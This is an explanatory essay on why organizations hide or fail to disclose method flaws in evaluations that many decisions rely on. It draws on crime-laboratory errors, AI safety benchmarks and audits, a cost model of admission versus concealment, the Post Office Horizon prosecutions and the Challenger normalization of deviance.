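# Why organizations bury flaws in evaluations that many decisions rely on

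## How one evaluation comes to support many decisions

An evaluation is a test or measurement whose result people use to make decisions. Examples include a blood test in a drunk-driving prosecution and a test of whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone build a weapon. Someone other than the evaluator usually makes these downstream decisions. In a drunk-driving case, a chemist measures the alcohol in a blood sample, and a prosecutor, a defense lawyer and a judge act on the result. If the test works badly, all of their decisions are open to doubt, and the organization that runs the test is often the first in a position to know.

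In criminal cases the evaluator is typically a crime laboratory, which examines drugs, blood, DNA, fingerprints and other physical evidence for police, prosecutors and courts. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) counted 326 such laboratories and laboratory systems in the United States, which received a total of 3.3 million requests for analysis in 2020. AI laboratories test the models they develop, and sometimes an outside evaluator, meaning a nonprofit, company or government institute that did not develop the model, tests them too. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

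### Why decision-makers share evaluations

The most obvious reason for relying on one evaluation for many decisions is money. The laboratories that Brooks surveyed had a combined budget of about $2 billion, an average of $620 per request, and they ended the year with 710,900 requests more than 30 days old. If police, prosecution and defense each paid for a separate analysis, both costs and the backlog would grow.

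A hospital or a tax office that wants to use an AI model rarely has the expertise to judge whether it is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such buyers should be able to rely on shared assessments by independent auditors, which would give them a common reference point and spare them the work of checking each model alone. This would help buyers, but one bad assessment would affect all those who relied on it.

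A shared test also makes results comparable, since two breath readings or two models' scores mean little side by side unless the same method produced both. Sometimes the law accepts only the shared evaluation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes a list of breath-testing devices that conform to its specifications, which require testing each device at five alcohol concentrations from zero to 0.160. NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017) added twelve instruments in one update. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Approved Evidential Breath Testing Devices* restricts confirmation tests in the department's alcohol program to devices on that list. In the European Union, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains, regulators presume that a developer who follows the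 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's commitments include model evaluations.

Legal acceptance of a test protects the people who rely on it. An employer who used a listed breath tester, or a buyer who can cite an independent audit, has evidence that they took reasonable care. They therefore have less reason to ask how the test works.

Decisions that share an evaluation are all exposed to its method flaws. A method flaw is a defect in how an evaluation works, and it can affect every result the evaluation has produced. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much results can change when only the scorer changes. The study separated five benchmarks of how often AI models give harmful answers into their questions and their scorers, each consisting of an AI judge with its instructions and cutoff.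 Thirteen models answered every question once, and all five scorers then graded the same answers. On the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97 percent of the answers unsafe, while the other four marked about 45, 35, 29 and 12 percent. Harmfulness has no agreed true value, so the spread alone does not show which scorer is right. But a scorer that marks nearly everything unsafe is little use for telling a safe model from a dangerous one, and that defect affects every score it gives.

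The effect on decisions was uneven, though. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out that scorer and ranked the models under the remaining combinations, the models at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. A flaw can affect every result and still change only some decisions. Much of the argument over disclosure is about materiality, which is whether the flaw could have changed a particular decision.

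### From a blood sample to a later sentence

Suppose a crime laboratory calibrates its instrument with a solution weaker than the label states, so every blood alcohol reading is about 15 percent too high. A driver has 0.078 grams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood, just under the legal limit of 0.08. The laboratory reports 0.09, and the prosecutor files a charge based on that result. The defense lawyer, who has no independent measurement, advises the driver to plead guilty, and the driver does.

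In the US federal courts, 97.7 percent of cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in guilty pleas and 2.3 percent went to trial, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Without a trial, no outsider has the chance to question the chemist under oath about the calibration solution.

Some years later, a federal court convicts the same person of something else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), the judge looks up a range of months in a table by offense level, from 1 to 43, and criminal history category, from I to VI, which depends on prior convictions. The old plea can raise the category. The judge works from the record of the conviction and does not need to see the blood test. This is an error cascade, in which a flaw in one evaluation spreads to the decisions that relied on that evaluation, and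 then to further decisions that relied on those. Correcting the laboratory's report does not undo the cascade, so someone has to carry out a look-back review, a search through past decisions for the ones the flaw affected.

Laboratories have ways to catch such a flaw early. One is validation, which means trying a method on samples of known content before using it on real cases. Courts have not always insisted on it. *European exonerations*, a 2026 study of wrongful convictions, lists microscopic hair analysis and bite mark comparison among the techniques that courts once accepted and that have since been discredited for lack of validation. Another is accreditation, a periodic check of a laboratory's procedures and competence by an outside professional body. In the census by Brooks, nine in ten laboratories were accredited in at least one discipline. About 98 percent gave their analysts samples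 that the analysts knew to be tests, but only 11 percent used blind tests, in which the analyst takes the sample for ordinary work. A test that analysts recognize measures what they can do with care, and is a weaker guide to how they perform in routine work.

If those checks fail, the defendant depends on the prosecutor's duty to disclose favorable evidence. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, withholding such evidence from a defendant who asked for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. This applies "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution," according to TMCEC's *Brady v. Maryland* (2023), a summary from a training body for Texas municipal courts. The Court's decision in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) made prosecutors answerable even for evidence that the police never passed on to them. It also restated that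 evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have led to a different result. The duty extends to evidence held by the state crime laboratory, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. But the prosecutor may never have heard of the calibration solution, so in practice the duty works only if the laboratory tells the prosecutor about the problem.

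### From a test score to a regulator's file

Suppose an AI laboratory tests a new model on tasks that someone making biological weapons would have to carry out. The laboratory has a release gate, a rule that allows it to release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model scores below 20 percent. The test environment, the computer system in which the model runs and is scored, cuts off every attempt after ten minutes and counts unfinished attempts as failures. The model scores 18 percent, but it would have scored 30 percent with enough time.

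The gate is part of the company's safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits the most serious risks. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires companies to publish a framework if they train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company must describe its thresholds and how it reviews its assessments when deciding on a release, but it chooses the thresholds itself. By the time it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law allows this summary to appear in a system card, the document describing a model's tests and known risks, and the company reports the 18 percent there.

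A hospital then considers buying the model, and its auditor reads the card. If the auditor only checks the statement against the company's records, the auditor will confirm it, because the test did produce 18 percent. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organization behind it. They want auditors to be free to define their own measures. The invented case suggests why, since an auditor who reran the same test in the same environment would get much the same wrong answer.

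The number also reaches regulators. Signatories of the EU code submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among its contents. The code normally calls for independent external evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes an exemption for a model that its developer can show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison draws partly on benchmark performance, so a flawed score could help exempt a later model from independent external evaluation.

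The criminal and AI chains differ in how long a flawed result matters and in how the law treats honest error. A conviction stays on the record for years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the AI system changes. A flawed AI score therefore matters for less time, unless later decisions have used it as a baseline. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, an exemption that *Brady* lacks.

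### Mistakes, misconduct and method flaws

The weak calibration solution and the ten-minute cutoff are both method flaws, which spread differently from other kinds of error. *Examples of Errors in Forensic Science*, a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes mislabeled evidence, contamination and breaks in the chain of custody. A mistake like that often spoils a single case. An analyst who invents results endangers every case he or she handled, but the laboratory can dismiss the analyst and retest those cases. A method flaw also affects the results of careful and honest analysts, so dismissing an analyst does not fix it.

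In *Error and its Meaning in Forensic Science*, Christensen, Crowder and colleagues (2014) complain that courts and practitioners often confuse scientific error with practitioners' mistakes. They distinguish practitioner error from instrument error, statistical error and method error. They would presumably classify the calibration problem as instrument error, but its consequences are like those of a method error because it shifts every reading.

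The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) describes a study in which the consultant John Morgan reviewed 732 exoneration cases and 1,391 forensic examinations, and found errors in 891 of the examinations. Almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who violated basic standards. Most of the faulty testimony on hair comparison met the standards of its day, so an examiner could follow the rules and still mislead the court. Of 130 errors in drug analysis, 129 came from test kits that officers used in the field and one came from a laboratory. The cases all come from a registry category for false or misleading forensic evidence, so they cannot show how common errors are in everyday forensic work.

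In the Canadian evidence, laboratory technique is a smaller part of the problem. *Exploratory research*, a 2026 study of 92 documented Canadian cases, found scientific evidence in about a third of them, and in the vast majority of those the errors lay in interpreting results, not in the analysis. But a rule for interpreting results is also part of a method, and a wrong rule causes errors in case after case, just as a bad calibration does. An organization that treats a flaw in its method as one analyst's mistake therefore has far fewer cases to reopen.

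### What counts as burying

An organization cannot disclose a flaw that nobody has noticed. If the chemists never rechecked the calibration solution, they may have been careless, but they did not bury a flaw. People who carry on despite a public flaw are not burying it either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* concluded in January 2026 that current AI safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a model is safe to deploy. In November, Khan and Hadfield-Menell still described benchmark results as routine evidence in system cards. Decision-makers who still treat those scores as proof of safety are ignoring a public warning.

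An organization buries a flaw in an evaluation when people inside it know about the flaw but don't tell those who relied on the evaluation. A laboratory director may order staff to keep calibration records from the prosecutor. A manager may limit a review to last month's samples, although the laboratory used the faulty calibration solution for two years. Or a chemist may note the problem in a logbook, mix a fresh solution and assume that somebody else will tell the courts. The chemist did not intend to deceive anyone, but a driver whose test relied on the faulty solution is as badly off as if the director had hidden the records.

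US disclosure law uses a similarly broad definition. The word "suppression" suggests intent, but accidental failures to disclose also count as suppression under *Brady*, as the treatise chapter *Chapter 7 Discovery* points out. The drawback is that the same word covers both a liar and a forgetful chemist, so it doesn't establish blame, and the reason for the failure to disclose has to be established separately.

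One explanation for that silence is that organizations fear the consequences of admitting a flaw. The more decisions rest on an evaluation, the more retesting, lawsuits and damage to its reputation an organization can expect from an admission, and the stronger its reason to keep quiet. A competing explanation is that burying is mostly unintentional, because the people who know of the flaw don't see what depends on the evaluation or have no way to pass the news on. The right remedy depends on the cause. Heavier penalties might sway a manager who is weighing the consequences, but they would do little to change the behavior of a chemist who thought the courts already knew about the flaw.

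The remaining view is that some refusals to reopen decisions are justified, because the flaw could not have changed them or because a review would take more resources than its corrections would justify. This view has some support in case law. In *Washington v. Davila*, a murder case summarized by Justia, the State had failed to disclose that a forensic scientist who analyzed some of the DNA evidence had been fired for incompetence. Washington's Supreme Court agreed that the information was favorable to the defense and that the State had suppressed it, but held that it was not material to the outcome of the trial. However, a court made that judgment, and it knew what had been suppressed. Accepting an organization's private decision that its own flaw does not matter requires much more trust.

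## The view that organizations hide flaws because admission is costly

An organization that judges its own flaw has a stake in the answer. If a crime laboratory admits that its weak calibration solution could have changed convictions, it has to pay for the consequences. If it decides the solution made no difference, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out later. On the cost view, the people in charge notice this incentive and act on it. They don't have to be unusually dishonest, since a conscientious manager with a tight budget has the same incentive. But the view depends on two claims that economists have studied: that outsiders are unlikely to discover the flaw, and that admitting it costs more than risking discovery.

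### Laboratories that nobody checks

The economist Roger Koppl blames many forensic errors on monopoly. In *Organization economics explains many forensic science errors* (2010), he writes that usually only one laboratory examines a piece of evidence, and normally only that laboratory interprets the results. A prosecutor who receives a wrong blood alcohol reading therefore has no second reading to compare it with. In *How to Improve Forensic Science*, Koppl argues that people working under such a monopoly have too little incentive to produce reliable analyses, and that competition would give them more.

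Koppl proposes giving each jurisdiction several competing laboratories. Someone would divide the evidence and send it to one, two or three of them, choosing the number and the laboratories at random. A chemist who cannot tell whether a rival has part of the same sample has to assume that one does. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that published his study, recommends telling laboratories that others will sometimes check their work, but not when. Most American laboratories instead test analysts with samples that the analysts recognize as tests.

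Koppl thinks extra tests would save money. In a Forbes article that Marginal Revolution's *CSI on Trial* (2008) quotes at length, he calls them cheap compared with the cost of error, which includes imprisoning innocent people. But the savings would go to taxpayers and defendants, while the laboratory would only be embarrassed by the errors found. That may be why laboratories have been slow to arrange such checks themselves.

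Reason's *Breaking Up the Forensics Monopoly* concedes that more government oversight would help, but treats the lack of competition as the core problem. Better training also has limits. Slides posted by the National Academies describe the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings after three of its top experts agreed on a fingerprint match.

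An organization that knows of a flaw can more safely stay silent about it if it has a monopoly. But Koppl's argument also applies when no one knows of the flaw. He attributes some mistakes in police laboratories to "an unconscious desire to help their 'clients,'" and an analyst with an unconscious bias isn't deliberately hiding anything. Rivals are also less useful against flaws that a whole profession shares. A second laboratory would probably have caught the weak calibration solution because it would have used a different batch, but two examiners trained in the same discredited method of hair comparison might have agreed with each other.

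### When offenders report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked when it makes sense for people to turn themselves in. In their basic model, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders confess in return for a smaller but certain fine. An offender who cares only about the expected fine will confess if the fine for confessing is no more than the fine for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the authority examines three people in ten and fines the offenders it catches $100,000, it can get confessions by charging those who confess $30,000 or less.

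The best policy in the model is to set the fine for confessing exactly at that limit. Everyone who causes harm then confesses. The harmful act becomes no more attractive, because offenders expect to pay as much as before. The authority saves the cost of examining those who have confessed, and people who dislike risk also gain, because a known fine replaces an uncertain one. When the authority already knows of the harm and is looking for the culprit, Kaplow and Shavell recommend a discount for confessing that is large when the authority has little evidence and shrinks as it gathers more.

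They offer three explanations for why many offenders still keep quiet. The discount for confessing may be too small, and they think it often is, even where punishment is far from certain. Some offenders underestimate the risk or don't realize what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is listed as toxic. Others have good reason to think that nobody will catch them. This last explanation fits a laboratory whose work nobody repeats.

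The theory applies only partly to flawed evaluations. An authority can set a fine at any level because a fine only transfers money. But when a laboratory admits a flaw, much of the burden is work, such as finding files and retesting blood, which has to be done even if the authority is lenient.

### A worked illustration

A small model puts the two arguments together. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let A be the cost of admitting a flaw now and C the expected cost of concealing it:

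A = K + rN

C = qm(K + r(N + gT))

K is the loss of reputation, r is the cost of reopening one decision, and N is the number of past decisions that relied on the evaluation. If the organization says nothing and keeps using the method, it adds g new decisions a year for the T years until the flaw is exposed. The chance that the flaw is ever exposed is q, and m is a multiplier for the harsher treatment of organizations that hid what they knew.

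Suppose, in millions of dollars, that K is 10 and r is 0.02, so that reopening a decision costs $20,000. The laboratory makes 100 new decisions a year, exposure would take five years, its chance is 0.3 and the multiplier is 2. With 100 past decisions, admission costs 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 12. Concealment costs 0.3 × 2 × (10 + 0.02 × 600) = 13.2, so the laboratory saves money by speaking up. Other values give different answers:

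| Past decisions (N) | Chance of exposure (q) | Cost of admission (A) | Expected cost of concealment (C) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 12 | 13.2 | Admission |
| 250 | 0.3 | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 50 | 36 | Concealment |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Admission |

These results depend on the product qm. With a chance q of 0.3 and a multiplier m of 2, qm is 0.6, so a laboratory that conceals a flaw expects to pay only 60 percent of the eventual bill. The saving grows with the number of past decisions, N, and once N exceeds 250 it outweighs the cost of the extra decisions made in the meantime. If qm is at least 1, there is no saving, and concealment costs more than admission whatever the value of N. The threshold qm = 1 is Kaplow and Shavell's condition in another form.

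A higher penalty can substitute for a higher chance of exposure, but only up to a limit, which Kaplow and Shavell interpret as the offender's wealth. In the example with 2,000 past decisions, an exposed laboratory would owe 120 million, which it may not have. For widely used evaluations, making exposure more likely is probably more dependable than raising the penalty.

Delay strengthens the financial incentive to conceal a flaw. Each year of waiting adds 100 decisions, which raises the cost of admission by 2 million but the expected cost of concealment by only 1.2 million. The laboratory would have saved money by admitting its flaw at 100 decisions, but suppose its director waits two years to be sure of the facts. With 300 past decisions, and exposure still five years off, admission costs 16 million and concealment has an expected cost of 15.6 million, so concealment is now cheaper even though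 nobody set out to hide the flaw.

The laboratory has an even stronger incentive to mix a correct solution and tell nobody. This adds no new flawed decisions, so the expected cost of concealment falls to 60 percent of the cost of admission, regardless of the number of past decisions. With 100 past decisions, the expected cost is 7.2 for concealment and 12 for admission. Future defendants benefit from the repair, but people already convicted don't learn about the flaw.

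Forgiveness alone would not solve this. If the public completely forgave a laboratory for coming forward, K would drop out of the cost of admission, but with 2,000 past decisions, admission would still cost 40, compared with 36 for concealment. For admission to cost less, someone else would have to pay for part of the reopening, or exposure would have to become more likely.

The model counts a wrongly convicted driver only as a file that costs $20,000 to reopen. If managers also counted an average harm of $10,000 for each decision that never came to light, concealment with 2,000 past decisions would cost about 53.5, and admission would again be cheaper. The model also leaves out conscience, although some chemists would report a flaw whatever it cost their employer. Finally, it treats q as known, but real managers have to guess it, and those who are sure their system works may never make the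 calculation.

This view also treats the organization as one person. A manager who expects to leave in three years may never face an exposure that comes in five, but would face the consequences of admitting a flaw immediately. Angelucci and Han, in a study of corporate crime, note that reporting schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare. A company may therefore have good reason to admit a flaw when the only manager who knows about it does not.

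### The Horizon prosecutions

None of this proves that real organizations stay silent for these reasons. Evidence of motive has to come from what people wrote and said while they were deciding, and few organizations have had to publish as much of that as the British Post Office. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, began work in 2020. According to its timeline (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), it became a statutory inquiry in June 2021, which gave Williams the power to compel witnesses and documents.

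Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded more cash than auditors found in a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and in many cases prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. Debts, dismissals and convictions thus depended on Horizon's evaluation of branch accounts. But bugs in the software could also produce a shortfall. BBC News' *Vennells told not to make Post Office front page news* counts 983 convictions across the UK between 1999 and 2015, most of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

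The Post Office commissioned Horizon, claimed to be the victim of the thefts and conducted the prosecutions. Its usual expert on Horizon's reliability worked for Fujitsu, the company that built the system. This was a nearly complete example of the monopoly Koppl describes.

### The review that the Post Office did not commission

In July 2010 the managing director, David Smith, ordered an internal investigation while Members of Parliament were asking about Horizon and Channel 4 was planning a news item. Staff replied in emails that the inquiry later published as the Post Office's *Challenges as to the Integrity of Horizon* (2025). They had considered paying for an independent expert report but decided against it because it would be expensive and "heavily caveated" and might not prevent claims.

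The same staff were confident that Horizon worked, and believed that the sub-postmasters or their assistants "did have their hands in the till." One manager recalled a case in Cleveleys, in the north of England, in which the Post Office had paid £187,500 to settle after an expert showed how Horizon could have caused the error. He thought the Post Office could have refuted the expert if anyone had used its transaction records.

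Rod Ismay, the head of product and branch accounting, put the arguments into a long report dated 2 August. Ismay (2010) counted 230 criminal cases that had gone to court since 2005, with 169 defendants found guilty. He argued against an independent review, saying that critics would keep asking "what if," each upgrade of Horizon would make the findings out of date, and the accounting firms that staff had consulted would attach large caveats. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if people thought it doubted its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed." He added that a review would raise a question for the Court of Appeal about past prosecutions and imprisonments.

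The warning covers both pending and closed cases, much as the model does. In *The Ismay Report*, published by Post Office Scandal, the journalist Nick Wallis considers it one of the most egregious sentences in the whole affair and writes that the Post Office heeded it. Ismay clearly foresaw the consequences of a review, but it is less clear whether they decided the matter. Several departments had already agreed not to commission one, for the other reasons on his list. Ismay also wrote that he remained satisfied that theft explained the missing money. He described known faults, including one that had affected barcode payments since 2005 and Fujitsu had traced to software, but he judged them irrelevant to the disputed cases.

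So in 2010 Post Office managers were weighing the cost of an investigation that they expected to find nothing. This falls short of burying a known flaw, but it suggests that the costs in the model can take effect earlier than they do in the model, by discouraging an organization from finding out whether it has a flaw. The report stayed in use, and Ismay sent it to Chris Day, by then his superior, in an email that the inquiry released as *Horizon Challenges* (2011). The report became public only in 2021. Smith told Wallis that he did not remember it.

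### The expert who left out the bugs

In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to look into sub-postmasters' complaints. Their interim report of 8 July 2013 described two defects in Horizon Online (the version introduced in 2010) that had affected 76 branches. The first had come to light in September 2010, a month after Ismay wrote his report. The Post Office failed to find the cause of the second in 2012 and wrote off the missing sum.

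In late June, Simon Clarke, a barrister at the Post Office's criminal law firm, Cartwright King, learned that the accountants had heard about the bugs from Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer whom the Post Office used as its expert witness. Clarke then reread statements that Jenkins had signed between October 2012 and April 2013. He set out his conclusions on 15 July in the *Advice on the Use of Expert Evidence*, which the inquiry published in 2025. Jenkins had explained that Horizon contained checks to detect bugs and said he fully believed it recorded data accurately, but he never mentioned that anyone had found a bug. Clarke wrote that a reader would have to conclude there were none.

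English law requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defense. This test is easier for a defendant to meet than materiality under *Brady*. Clarke had no doubt that information about the bugs met this test wherever a defendant had blamed Horizon. Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert, and his omission had put the Post Office in breach of its duty as a prosecutor. Some people who had already been convicted were still entitled to learn about the bugs.

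Clarke expressly left aside why Jenkins had said nothing, so his advice is not evidence that the engineer's silence was calculated. He also recorded that the Post Office's head of criminal litigation had been unaware of bugs that others in the organization knew about, which fits the competing explanation that people did not pass the knowledge on. Ignorance could no longer excuse anyone who had read Clarke's advice, so what the Post Office did in the summer of 2013 is a better test of motive than anything it did before.

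### How far back to look

A few days before Second Sight reported, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, was collecting proposals for a response. One was for outside lawyers to review the prosecutions of the past 12 to 18 months, the period since the Post Office had separated from Royal Mail. Vennells asked why they would not review all false accounting cases from the past five to ten years.

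Mark Davies, who ran the Post Office's media relations, replied to Vennells alone. If the Post Office promised to look at past cases, he wrote, "we will open this up very significantly, into front page news" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024, hearing transcript of 23 May 2024). Vennells answered that she would follow his advice. She said the most urgent objective was to manage the media. The other was to address the campaigners' concerns, since "otherwise they will call for reopening cases."

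This document links the scope of a review to what the organization stood to lose by admitting flaws more directly than any other in the affair. In the model's terms, Davies was worried mainly about K, the loss of reputation, while Vennells's remark about reopening cases is closer to rN. Under questioning, Vennells accepted that press coverage was a grossly improper basis for deciding the scope of a review, and that a full review "may well have" avoided a lost decade.

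She denied that the exchange had settled anything. She said that a decision of that importance would have gone to the board, and that she had believed in a mediation scheme open to any sub-postmaster who came forward. She also said that Davies and others thought there were few cases and wanted to prevent exaggeration. The emails show that fear of publicity entered the discussion about how far back to look, but not that it was decisive. BBC News nevertheless reported, without qualification, that the Post Office had dropped the wider review for that reason.

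Cartwright King did carry out a review, but according to Post Office Scandal's *The first Clarke Advice*, it covered only prosecutions after 2010. The cutoff was presumably chosen because both known bugs were in Horizon Online, but it left out everyone convicted on evidence from the older system.

### Minutes and a matter of wording

Clarke had also advised the Post Office to gather all reports of Horizon problems in one place, so that future experts and prosecutors would know about them. Staff began holding a weekly conference call for this purpose. On 2 August, after three calls, Clarke (2013) wrote in *The Duty to Record and Retain Material* that he had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes of an earlier call (the word relayed to him was "shredded"). He had also heard that someone had advised the Post Office that it would not have to disclose anything that was not minuted.

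He rejected this advice as wrong in law and in principle. He warned that deciding not to keep records in order to avoid disclosure could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. If the account that reached Clarke was accurate, the instruction to destroy minutes is stronger evidence of calculation than the emails about front pages, because it had little purpose except to make exposure less likely. But the account is secondhand, and Clarke did not name the person who gave the instruction.

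The Post Office also needed to tell Fujitsu why it wanted a different expert. In a draft explanation, which the inquiry released in *General Advice* (2024), its lawyers wrote that an expert witness should have some distance from the Second Sight investigation. In private, however, they said "the real worry" was the expert who seemed to have known of problems and left them out, according to a note of a 10 July meeting that counsel read out at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). Vennells said nobody had passed this on to her and that she had not received Clarke's advice either.

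By October Vennells knew at least part of it. In an email to the chair, Alice Perkins, she mentioned disclosure obligations over an "unsafe witness" and added, "We do not think it is material but it could be high profile." Asked what "material" meant, she suggested that the lawyers had found only a small number of cases that needed disclosure. But a flaw that affects few cases can still have changed the outcome of each one. Vennells could not identify who had judged the matter immaterial, and Clarke had concluded nearly the opposite in advice given three months earlier.

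### What courts and the inquiry have found

In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021), 42 people challenged their convictions in the Court of Appeal. Computer Weekly reported that the judges quashed 39, both because the computer evidence was potentially unreliable and because the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. According to *Hamilton & Ors v Post Office Ltd*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, the court found that the Post Office had deliberately chosen not to comply with its obligations.

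Prosecutors who deliberately neglect disclosure may fear reopened convictions, or they may be so sure of the defendants' guilt that they see nothing worth disclosing. The 2010 emails fit certainty about guilt better, while the 2013 exchanges better fit fear of reopened convictions.

Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system was capable of error, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. Those who "should have known" could include people who failed to find out. The volume deals with the victims and their compensation, and the five remaining volumes will cover who decided what. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that he was some months from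 finishing them and was still sending warning letters to those he intended to criticize. The police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

Exposure has been expensive. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that more than £1.2 billion in compensation had been paid so far to 9,100 people. Smith and Vennells had both left before the Court of Appeal ruled, so if either of them ever compared the costs of admission and concealment, most of the costs of concealment were still to come when they left.

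### Silence without a recorded motive

On 12 July 2013 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, wrote to Vennells to ask how many convictions the Horizon problems might affect. She passed the letter to the general counsel, Susan Crichton, and testified that she had not told Crichton to leave anything out. Vennells accepted at the inquiry that the Post Office should have told the commission promptly about its concerns over Jenkins but did not do so for years. This failure to disclose had serious consequences, because the commission could have referred cases much sooner. Vennells gave no reason for the omission in her testimony. Fear of reopened convictions would explain it, but so would Crichton answering only the question in the letter.

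Reviews can also be slow after a flaw is public. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that the department's review of those cases was still dragging. By then it was widely known in Britain that Horizon was unreliable, so the department could not have been hoping to hide the flaw. The review may have been slow simply because reopening old cases takes money and staff time. A long delay on its own is therefore weak evidence that anyone is concealing a flaw.

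## The view that flaws stay hidden without anyone deciding to hide them

The Post Office staff who decided against an independent review in 2010 worried about what it would cost, but they also thought that Horizon worked. If they meant it, that belief alone explains much of their decision. People rarely search for flaws in a system they trust, and they tend to explain away the signs of one. Others in the organization knew about particular bugs that the head of criminal litigation had never heard of. A flaw can stay hidden in this way without anyone weighing whether to reveal it. Some people see the evidence and fail to recognize it, while others recognize it but the news never reaches anyone who relied on the evaluation.

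### How honest examiners miss errors

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and favor evidence that fits what one already expects. In *The forensic confirmation bias*, Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) applied classic psychological research on such effects to crime laboratories. They argue that context can distort both what examiners perceive and what they conclude, and illustrate this with the Mayfield fingerprint error.

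*Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science* (Kukucka, 2021), a set of training slides, cites an experiment by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint experts re-examined prints they had already judged, this time after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some contradicted their earlier conclusions. The new information may not explain every reversal, because experts sometimes disagree with themselves without it. But none of these experts had an obvious reason to lie, and Kukucka stresses that cognitive bias is "NOT an ethical, motivational, or competency issue."

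Kukucka's *Combating Confirmation Bias* describes the case of Barry Laughman, who confessed to raping and killing an elderly neighbor. The rapist had type A blood and Laughman had type B, which should have counted heavily against the confession. A chemist treated the mismatch as a puzzle to solve and came up with theories to explain it, and Laughman spent 16 years in prison. People who trust a method can explain away evidence against it in the same way, by blaming contamination, an odd sample or a hostile expert.

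Experience does not necessarily correct this. Suppose an examiner links a suspect to a crime and a jury convicts. The examiner may take the verdict as confirmation, even though the jury relied partly on the examiner. After a few hundred such cases, the examiner will feel very sure of the method but may never have learned whether any of the conclusions were right.

*Cognitive bias and blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries, who on the whole regarded their own judgments as nearly infallible. Most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many accepted that bias affected other fields or other examiners but not themselves. These results suggest that many examiners would be slow to believe in a flaw, though the survey did not cover what they do when they learn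 of one.

### How warning signs become routine

Individual bias does not explain why a whole group would overlook the same problem for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in a booster rocket. Vaughan went through NASA's records and came to doubt the common conclusion that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

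Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, so by the original standard it was a serious warning. They studied it and concluded that the seal had enough margin to work anyway, and the shuttle flew again without trouble. When they found more damage later, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept something its own standards would once have ruled out. The engineers did this openly, documented their reasoning, and thought they were following the rules.

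If this view is right, nobody in a crime laboratory will remember deciding to hide a flaw. A chemist accepts a slightly inaccurate calibration reading because the last one was also inaccurate and nothing went wrong. New staff learn the looser standard as normal. Years later, an outsider compares the practice with the written standard and is shocked, while the staff are surprised that anyone objects.

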